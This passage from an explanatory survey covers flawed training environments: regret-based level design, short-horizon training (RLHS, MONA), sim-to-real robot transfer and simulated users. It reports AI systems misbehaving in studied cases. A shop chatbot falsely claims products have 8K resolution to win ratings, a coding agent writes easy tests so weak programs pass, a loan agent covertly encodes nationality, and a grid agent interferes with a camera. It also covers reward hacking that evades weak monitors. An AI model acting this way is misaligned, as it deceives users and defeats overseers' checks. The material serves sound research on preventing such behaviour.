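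The thresholds depend on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input had one layer for the position of the cheese and six identical layers for the position of the dish, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers used one layer for each, domain randomisation was fairly robust even with a small share of unusual cases. The extra layers harmed domain randomisation much more than they harmed the regret-based methods. The 1% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many unusual cases another system would need.

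### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, level editing with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomisation. The estimator treats the agent's best result so far as the best possible. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent that spends its time on keys is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent always opens one of the three chests before time runs out. Its best result equals its average, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. In a level with plenty of chests, the same agent might open two on average and three at best, for an estimated regret of 1. The adversary will choose the second level over the first, although the first is the one that would correct the agent. In the experiment, the practical estimator did not raise the share of distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests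 as it had in the other mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the flexibility of level editing then became a disadvantage because it let biased estimates mislead the adversary further.

### What the guarantee requires

The simulator has to be able to produce distinguishing levels, but its designers do not have to recognise them or know the proxy goal. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent needs some other safeguard, such as asking an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

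The reward also has to be right in the distinguishing levels, which is hard to ensure because designers may never have thought about those cases. Searching for high-regret levels could amplify a mistake in the reward. Suppose a glitch in one level lets a mouse collect the cheese five times. A mouse that behaves as intended earns 1 there and has a regret of 4, compared with at most 1 for ignoring the cheese in a normal level. Once its regret estimates reflect the glitch, the method will train the agent on that level in preference to the others.

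Theorem 2 becomes weaker if the agent cannot see everything about its level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the wrong door ends the episode. The best a mouse can do is choose at random, with a regret of 0.5. A mouse that chooses doors at random but fetches cheese in plain view only half the time also has a worst-case regret of 0.5, so by this criterion it is as good as one that always fetches visible cheese.

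Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that minimax regret training can stall because the adversary keeps choosing levels in which the agent cannot improve, so the agent stops learning in the others. They propose a stricter objective that chooses among the policies with the lowest worst-case regret, and an algorithm, ReMiDi, whose agents kept learning in their tests.

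In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticize regret more generally, arguing that a shortfall from the best possible result does not show whether an agent did any harm. They use two other reference points, the baseline value and the orthogonal value. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get if events unfolded in a simple way unrelated to their preferences, so that, for example, the benefits of past human work disappeared. An outcome is catastrophic to degree η if its value is at most the baseline value minus η times the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values.

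Suppose that the baseline value is 50 and the orthogonal value is 0 in two environments. In the first, the best policy earns 100 and the agent earns 60. In the second, the best policy earns 60 and the agent earns 20. The regret is 40 in both, but the agent ends up 10 above the baseline in the first environment and 30 below it in the second, which is 60% of what people stood to lose. Minimising worst-case regret gives both failures equal weight. A guarantee of very low regret would still rule out large losses wherever the best policy does at least as well as the baseline.

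### Goals left over from earlier training

Many AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives, so the current mix of levels is only part of their training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most were trained to find one target object and then another. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings. A single preference score per object predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of held-out pairings, so the agents behaved fairly consistently in situations they hadn't been trained on.

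Agents often still preferred features of the first target after training on the second, even if the second target did not share them. If the targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned less about the second target's other feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore considerably change an agent's final preferences. This suggests that adding distinguishing levels late in training may be less effective than including them from the start, although the experiment did not test this directly.

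These agents usually favoured shape over colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. Brown and Young's simple model can predict such preferences from an agent's training history, but they fitted and tested it only on small agents in mazes.

Evidence from larger systems is less controlled. In a reply collected in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Rohin Shah recalled how his team found its examples of goal misgeneralisation. The team had to adjust one gridworld a good deal before it gave clear results, but an example with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, needed no adjustment.

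*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, warns that training on human feedback may reward answers that only appear correct. Better training levels alone could not fix this, because the fault would be in the reward. The survey also considers models that score each step of an agent's reasoning. Most of the evidence for these models comes from mathematics, where a reader can check each step separately. This evidence does not show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

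## Experiments on short and long horizons

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, and a rater usually judges an answer right after reading it, so the training horizon ends before anyone has acted on the advice. Experiments with simulated shops show that a short horizon can teach a chatbot to mislead its users. In other experiments a short horizon prevented misbehaviour, because the agent no longer gained by setting up an undeserved reward several steps in advance. The training reward was flawed in both groups of experiments, so unlike the theorems, they do not isolate the effect of the environment model.

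### Ratings given before the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise customers. Customers who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation can only predict how their purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's answers influence that prediction. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by finding a better product or by making the customer too optimistic.

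The main task was an online shop, and two others involved choosing restaurants and courses. The chatbot knows the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer needs one feature and has to ask about it. A customer who buys nothing has a utility of 0, and one who buys something without the required feature has −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

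In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, which pleases the customer at first but lowers utility by 1 later.

A large language model played the customers and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. During training on immediate ratings, ratings rose and customers' utility fell. One small model, Llama 2, reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility was −0.71, lower than if they had bought nothing.

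### Rating with simulated hindsight

To fix this, Liang and colleagues postpone the rating. The simulated customer first decides what to buy, a larger language model then simulates the outcome, and only then does the customer rate the conversation. The chatbot can still influence the decision, but its exaggerations do not change the features of the television the customer buys. With this change, Llama 2's average rating was only 0.41, but its customers' utility rose to 0.18. When Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model, the utility was still 0.12.

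Liang and colleagues also prove a bound for a rater who sees the first N steps after a conversation. The unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, this is 9 for N = 0, 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. They treat ordinary ratings as the case N = 0. The bound covers only what the rater has not yet seen, so it gives no protection against errors in the simulation.

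To test the method on people, they recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
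| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first rating, although one left its customers much worse off. But the purchases were hypothetical, and participants chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. Training with hindsight did not remove every error. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too.

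Training in the shop also affected answers on other subjects. Llama 3's average accuracy on four tests of whether a model invents facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Evidence from products in use supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o. It explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This may be a weakness of short-term ratings, but some people may also have a lasting wish to let an assistant decide for them.

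### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shortened the horizon on purpose. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If rₜ is the reward at step t, the two training methods choose the action at that step as follows:

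- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises rₜ + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …].
- MONA maximises rₜ + Aₜ.

Aₜ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much an action improves future prospects without seeing the action's results. MONA is equivalent to training with a discount factor of 0 and an extra reward for steps that look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. An early step that only prepares a later hack therefore earns no extra reward.

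The experiments compared the methods in three environments. In the first two, the agent was a version of Google's language model Gemini, and both methods used the same rewards for each step. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass those tests. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower training reward, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

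**Judging loan applications.** The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored more because it learned to let nationality influence its summaries without naming it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

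**Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The training reward is 1 for each box pushed in, minus a small time penalty. The ordinary agent learned to interfere with the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one. The researchers' ideal reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so pushing in both scores 2 in training and 0 under the ideal reward, before the time penalty.

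Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data to confirm the grid-world figures for neural networks. Ordinary training ended in reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and in the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA ended in the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases, with no reward hacking. Because this confirmation involved no new training runs, it checks only the original analysis.

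MONA also worked on a network that already interfered with the camera every time. The agent unlearned the interference in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA can therefore remove the strategy after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### How far ahead to look

In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough for the intended behaviour, and reward hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without reward hacking. With no approval, a very short-sighted agent failed at the task.

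The safe horizon was longer when the undesired strategy took more steps. Designers will seldom know how many steps it takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon. The relation is also not strict. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Similarly, in the examples of Samiei and colleagues, raising the discount factor can make a choice worse.

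How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's in every state. If approval equals the value of continuing with the best policy, MONA's policy is optimal. But real overseers will miss some good plans. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a mistake. An agent that depended on their approval would probably not have learned it.

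Their experiments do not measure this loss, because the extra reward available to the ordinary agent came from unwanted strategies. In a fourth task, an auction between two agents, ordinary training did not produce the collusion the researchers expected, so the comparison was inconclusive.

### What a short horizon leaves out

The results for the shop and for MONA are consistent. In the shop, the rating left out the customer's later loss from a bad purchase, and adding it gave the chatbot accurate information about something the designers cared about. In the loan task, the reward for the second step came from biased data, so passing it back to the summary rewarded the agent for hiding information there. In the grid world, the second box increased the training reward, but the designers considered it a loss.

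Shortening the horizon therefore helps when the later rewards are wrong and the agent can plan to exploit them, but does harm when they are right and nothing else represents them. Many tasks contain both kinds of reward. For example, if the shop let its own chatbot collect the delayed ratings, a longer horizon would include the customer's loss, but also a chance to talk the customer into a good rating after delivery.

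The short planning horizon that Jiang and colleagues recommend for faulty models limits the damage from wrong transition probabilities, whereas MONA limits the damage from a wrong reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is best for every sufficiently high discount factor, does not protect against a wrong reward.

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless warn against using outcomes to compute approval. In another loan experiment, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its score as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Hindsight worked better in the shop because the simulation checked each purchase against the product's actual features, whereas the outcome score in the loan task contained the bias.

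The shop experiments expose a weakness of MONA, because approval is also given before the outcome is known. An agent can gain approval in a single step by making a bad action look promising. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not prevent this and propose combining it with better methods of evaluating single steps.

### Objections to short-horizon training

Training an agent on an overseer's approval may reintroduce long-term aims. Suppose an overseer wants as many berries as possible and approves of every step she expects to lead to more. If she thinks seizing a neighbour's land would help, the agent will learn to seize it even though the agent itself doesn't look ahead. Defenders of the method reply that she would have to endorse this plan herself, whereas an agent rewarded for berries alone could learn it against her wishes. This reply is weaker if the agent can mislead her.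 It fails if she waits for the harvest before approving the earlier steps, because her approval then rewards those steps for the final outcome, as ordinary training does.

Short-horizon training also does not necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained to predict one word or word fragment at a time. In 2020, Richard Ngo raised the related concern that a model may learn to pursue its own goals within a task. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. An agent with long-term goals acquired elsewhere may still pursue them.

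The overseer also has to judge each step. If an agent sends an email, the reward in ordinary training can be given after the reply arrives, but an overseer who gives approval has to predict whether the email will help. She can take her time, since approval is needed only during training, and she can use other AI systems as assistants. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for 2025 systems, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking.

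Critics conclude that the method may never find a use, because developers will shorten long horizons anyway if they cause visible problems, and nobody will want to accept the method's drawbacks if the problems are invisible. Farquhar and colleagues think those drawbacks could be worth accepting where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor misses. In the loan task, hidden behaviour appeared even without such pressure. One run mistakenly rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the agent still conveyed it only indirectly. The researchers suspect that the original model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

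Heath tested whether a program could learn to give approval in the grid world. Two simple classifiers predicted how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to reward hacking, and the difference between the two predictions served as approval. The best agent never hacked the reward, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result may reflect too little training rather than safe approval.

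For language models, most of this evidence comes from two-step tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves training over many turns to future work, but expects that reward hacking may be more pronounced there because a model can exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions.

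## Robot experiments from simulation to the real world

Engineers usually train robots in simulation because trial and error on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A physics simulator calculates how the robot and nearby objects move, so errors in its physics are errors in the transition probabilities. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the real robot. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists factors that simulators often ignore, including friction, air resistance, sensor delays and changes in lighting. Researchers have tested many policies both in simulation and on real robots, and these tests form the largest body of experiments on wrong dynamics.

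### Policies that exploit simulator faults

Some early examples come from digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to simulated bodies or controllers and keeps the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects 32 anecdotes from this field, several of which involve faulty simulators.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could swim. His simulator calculated movement in short time steps, which worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly. The errors gave them energy that had no physical source, and they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

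A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with an upward force. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He scored the software higher for causing less mechanical stress. The simulator could not store very large numbers, so it recorded a large enough force as zero. The evolved software braked with enormous force and received perfect scores.

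Feldt's score was reasonable, since the same software would have scored very badly if he had applied it to the true forces. Another of Sims's experiments failed because of the reward instead. He rewarded creatures on land for their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also gain speed by falling, so a more accurate simulator would not have solved the problem.

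Optimisation, including reinforcement learning, tends to select policies whose performance the model overestimates. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, notes that policies trained with neural networks often exploit quirks of a simulator to do things that are impossible in reality.

### Correcting the simulator

The most direct remedy is to measure the simulator's errors and correct them. Engineers can send the same commands to the real and the simulated robot, record both movements, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the movements match. When Peng and colleagues made this comparison for a robot arm, the shoulder, elbow and wrist each deviated from the simulation by a different amount.

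Engineers can also wait for a policy to expose a fault and then repair it. The soft-robot researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. But one repair may not be enough. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found a result that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

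A correction can also go out of date. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times in a row without dropping it. After months of manual tuning, its first policy averaged 43.4 successes in simulation and 18.8 on the real hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the same policy, when tested again later, averaged 33.8 in simulation and only 4.0 on the real hand, presumably because both the hardware and the simulator had changed.

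### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many inaccurate simulators rather than one accurate one, in the hope that the policy will learn behaviour that works in all of them and therefore also in reality. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi added noise to simulations so that evolved controllers could not rely on details the simulator got wrong. In 2017, Josh Tobin and coauthors trained a network to locate objects using simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting.

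Tobin's version varies what the robot sees rather than how objects move. In OpenAI's cube project, researchers trained a network on simulated images to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without visual randomisation, the average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, so the estimates were useless. With it, the average error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

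Peng and colleagues randomised the dynamics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew new values for 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. If μ stands for these values and ρ for the distribution from which they come, training looks for the policy π that maximises

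E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ,

where R(π, μ) is the policy's return in the simulator with parameters μ. They compared four policies, with 10 to 28 real trials each:

| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| no randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% |
| randomisation, no memory | 83% | 67% |
| randomisation, sees its last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% |
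| randomisation, learned memory | 91% | 89% |

Designers still have to choose the ranges. Very wide ranges from the start make training slow, and OpenAI's researchers suspect that for a hard enough task it would fail altogether. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulator and widens the ranges as the policy improves. They tested it on the block task with 500 simulated and 10 real trials per policy:

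| Randomisation | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| ranges set by hand, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| automatic, after 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| automatic, after 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| automatic, after 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| automatic, longer run at larger scale | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| automatic, widest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with ranges set by hand and the one trained with automatic ranges for 13.8 days, because both had the same training time and network. The policy trained with automatic ranges scored slightly lower in simulation but did five times as well on the real hand. The simulated test used ranges similar to those set by hand, so it could not show that the other policy depended on them. The automatic ranges widened as training went on, so longer training may explain part of the later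 gains.

OpenAI then trained the hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Solving a difficult scramble required 43 successful moves. The best policy completed half of these moves in 60% of trials and all of them in 20% when sensors inside the cube tracked its faces. With cameras alone, it completed half in 20% of trials and never finished. The policy trained on manually set ranges averaged fewer than two successful moves.

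### Averages and worst cases

Domain randomisation maximises an average over the training range, which does not necessarily make a policy cautious. The delivery robot can take a bridge worth 30p − 20, where p is the chance of crossing safely, or a road worth 7.2. Suppose training draws p uniformly from 0.85 to 1. The bridge is then worth 7.75 on average, so the robot learns to take it. It would learn the same from a single simulator with p = 0.925, because the bridge's value is linear in p.

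A robust planner assumes the worst value in the range, 0.85. The bridge is then worth 5.5, so this planner takes the road and always gets 7.2. If a robot could measure p before choosing, it would take the bridge only when p is above about 0.907. Its average return would be 8.07, and its expected return would never be below 7.2. Measuring the real dynamics can therefore improve both the average and the worst case, as long as the measurement is safe and takes few resources.

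### Adversaries that push the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, includes the worst case in training. It treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is similar to an unexpected push against the robot's direction of movement. A second policy, the adversary, learns to apply such forces where they most reduce the robot's performance.

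In one experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary learned to apply different forces depending on whether the foot was in the air or on the ground. Pinto and colleagues found that policies trained against the adversary coped better with changes between training and test conditions. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so the results do not include a success rate on a real robot.

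Training against an adversary can improve a robot's performance even when nothing disturbs it during testing. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) confirmed this earlier finding in simulated tasks. It also found that training against one adversary protected reasonably well against random noise in the robot's actions, but a group of adversaries protected better against deliberate interference. The method worked only if training updated just the most harmful adversaries in the group. When it updated all of them, the policy did badly even against adversaries it had faced in training.

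The adversary also needs limits. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that an adversary can learn faster than the robot, apply forces that are too strong and make training unstable. A robot learns little if it falls over no matter what it does, just as the mouse learned little when its adversary chose mazes where it couldn't reach the cheese.

Adversarial training only approximates the guarantee of a robust MDP, because training may not find the adversary's worst forces or the policy's best response to them. Like planning with a rectangular set, it can also produce a policy that is too cautious, because the adversary can change its forces at every step while a real floor's friction stays roughly the same.

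### Working out the real dynamics

Adaptation relies on the real dynamics usually staying fixed during a task. A policy with memory can observe what its first actions do, infer how heavy or slippery an object is, and adjust. It can learn to do this in randomised training without explicit programming, because the dynamics differ between episodes and a policy that identifies them earns a higher return.

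In Peng's puck experiment, the randomised policy with a learned memory did better than the one without memory, by 8 percentage points in simulation and 22 points on the real arm. The size of the second difference is uncertain because the policy without memory had only 12 real trials.

OpenAI's researchers examined how their cube policy adapts during a trial. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the time needed to flip the cube fell by 1.6 seconds from the first flip, to about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory during a trial, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was at chance at the start of a trial but exceeded 80% a few seconds later. Accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50% to 60%, probably because mass matters less for this task.

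What a policy has learned can hurt its performance if the dynamics change. When the researchers changed the simulated physics mid-trial, the policy was more likely to fail than when they erased its memory. They suggest that it kept acting as if the old physics still applied. When they disabled a joint after ten flips, the policy gradually improved, but never did as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the beginning.

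Adaptation also requires that the robot can continue after its first mistakes. The real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, presumably before it had gathered enough information to adapt, and a drop ended the trial. The theorems on learning a fixed unknown environment have the same limitation.

### When reality is outside the training range

Peng and colleagues tested what happens if the training range omits something that differs in reality. They trained further policies with memory, each with one parameter held fixed and the rest randomised, and tested them on the real arm:

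| Not randomised in training | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
| nothing (all parameters randomised) | 89% |
| masses of the arm's parts | 64% |
| friction of the puck | 48% |
| delay between actions | 29% |
| noise in the sensors | 25% |

Omitting the delay or the sensor noise did more damage than omitting mass or friction. A designer who thinks of dynamics mainly as the physics of solid objects could easily leave out the delay and the noise, which mattered most.

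A change in the real environment does less harm if training covered similar conditions. When the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction, the arm still succeeded in 91% of trials. They had trained the arm on friction values from 0.1 to 5, so the new value was probably within that range.

Some policies also work under conditions that were absent from training. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn several faces of the cube when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, or when someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The researchers did not measure success rates under these conditions, so the demonstrations show that such transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

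Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler transfer in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They trained an agent on simulated Atari video games, then had it watch a real screen through a camera and play through a keyboard device. The aim was still to get a high score, but the images were noisier and the hardware was different. The agent's performance fell by 1,160% of the human level, which is possible because it had presumably far outscored people in simulation. An agent trained directly on the real equipment reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps.

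Training in the real world avoids simulator errors, but the training conditions may still be too narrow. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to distinguish two signals. After 5,000 generations, the circuit distinguished them perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on peculiarities of that one chip.

### Robots on a car production line

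Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers. One model kept track of the work and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. If this rate applies to each bracket and failures are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container without error about two-thirds of the time.

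This success rate comes from real factories, but it does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because there is no comparable figure from simulation. Google uses another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn real situations into simulated training data and to analyse failures. It has not said how much of the robot's skill came from that data. The Chinese journalist Song Ziqiao (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that a few more weeks of training greatly improved performance, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. Song adds that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line.

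Robots can reach a high success rate without a simulator. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier project in which seven robots learned from 580,000 real grasps and also reached 96%. The factory result shows that robots can now do this kind of work reliably under real conditions, but it is weak evidence about how well simulation prepares them for it.

In results from earlier in 2026, a humanoid's success rate varied widely by task. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own figures for the previous model. The humanoid picked objects up from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

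Engineers can also adapt a model with real data before they deploy it. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs on the robot needs only a few hours of data to adapt to a completely new robot body. Unlike a policy that adapts through its memory, this model does not have to learn about the new body while doing the job.

### Clumsy robots and misaligned robots

Most failures in these experiments are falls, dropped objects and missed targets. Ngo and colleagues would call them capability misgeneralisation rather than goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI's robot hand sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube, but it usually then turned that face back and continued with the original move, which suggests that its goal had not changed in the transfer to the real world.

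The design of the experiments partly explains why purposeful failures are rare. Peng and colleagues chose a new target for the puck at random in every training episode and gave its position to the policy. A policy that always pushed the puck to the same place would have earned little reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, running to the right earned as much reward in training as looking for the coin. Because the robot experiments varied the goal and tested the dynamics, they provide little evidence about how often robots would learn a wrong goal if training left the goal ambiguous.

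As in CoinRun, success rates can obscure why the arm failed. A puck that misses the target counts as a failure whether the arm pushed it clumsily or moved it competently to the wrong place.

A robot may also be pursuing the right goal when its method is odd. In a 1996 experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point in the air, but a fault in a new version of the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the point. The simulator's dynamics were wrong and the movement surprised the researchers, but the arm was doing what they had asked.

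Policies that exploit simulator faults are the clearest cases of competent and unintended behaviour, but their competence depends on the fault. In real water, a creature that twitches its body parts would gain no free energy and would probably not move forward. Such policies can still be dangerous, since Feldt's braking software could have destroyed a real aircraft. An exploit keeps working after transfer only if it depends on something that is also true in reality. Sims's falling towers meet that condition, but they came from a badly chosen reward.

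## Measurements of simulated users and tools for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents use simulators for much the same reasons as robot engineers. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles to practising in the real world. An agent that will handle refunds or flight bookings therefore often trains with a second language model playing the customer and software that imitates the company's systems. Li and colleagues found that researchers have good methods for checking whether such an environment works correctly, but have done much less to check how closely it resembles reality.

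### How the environment works

*LOGIGEN* (2026) generates environments of this kind automatically. Each contains business rules, a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a description of what the customer wants, which the simulated customer works from. At each step the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool, and the database rejects any change that breaks the rules. In training, a conversation lasts at most 50 turns, and the agent succeeds only if the database matches a target version at the end.

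The transition probabilities come from the customer's next message and the tool's response. In *LOGIGEN* the tools are deterministic, so only the customer is unpredictable. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, explicitly treat the user as the transition function. They argue that a model playing a user reacts almost deterministically, while real people rephrase, skip steps and get frustrated. The customer's first message is part of the start state, and the turn limit is a hard horizon.

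### People in place of simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each of three groups of people played the customer in every task. The people and simulators had the same tasks, agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) and automatic scoring.

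They compared the customers' messages along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | messages of at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
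| Reaction to errors | messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

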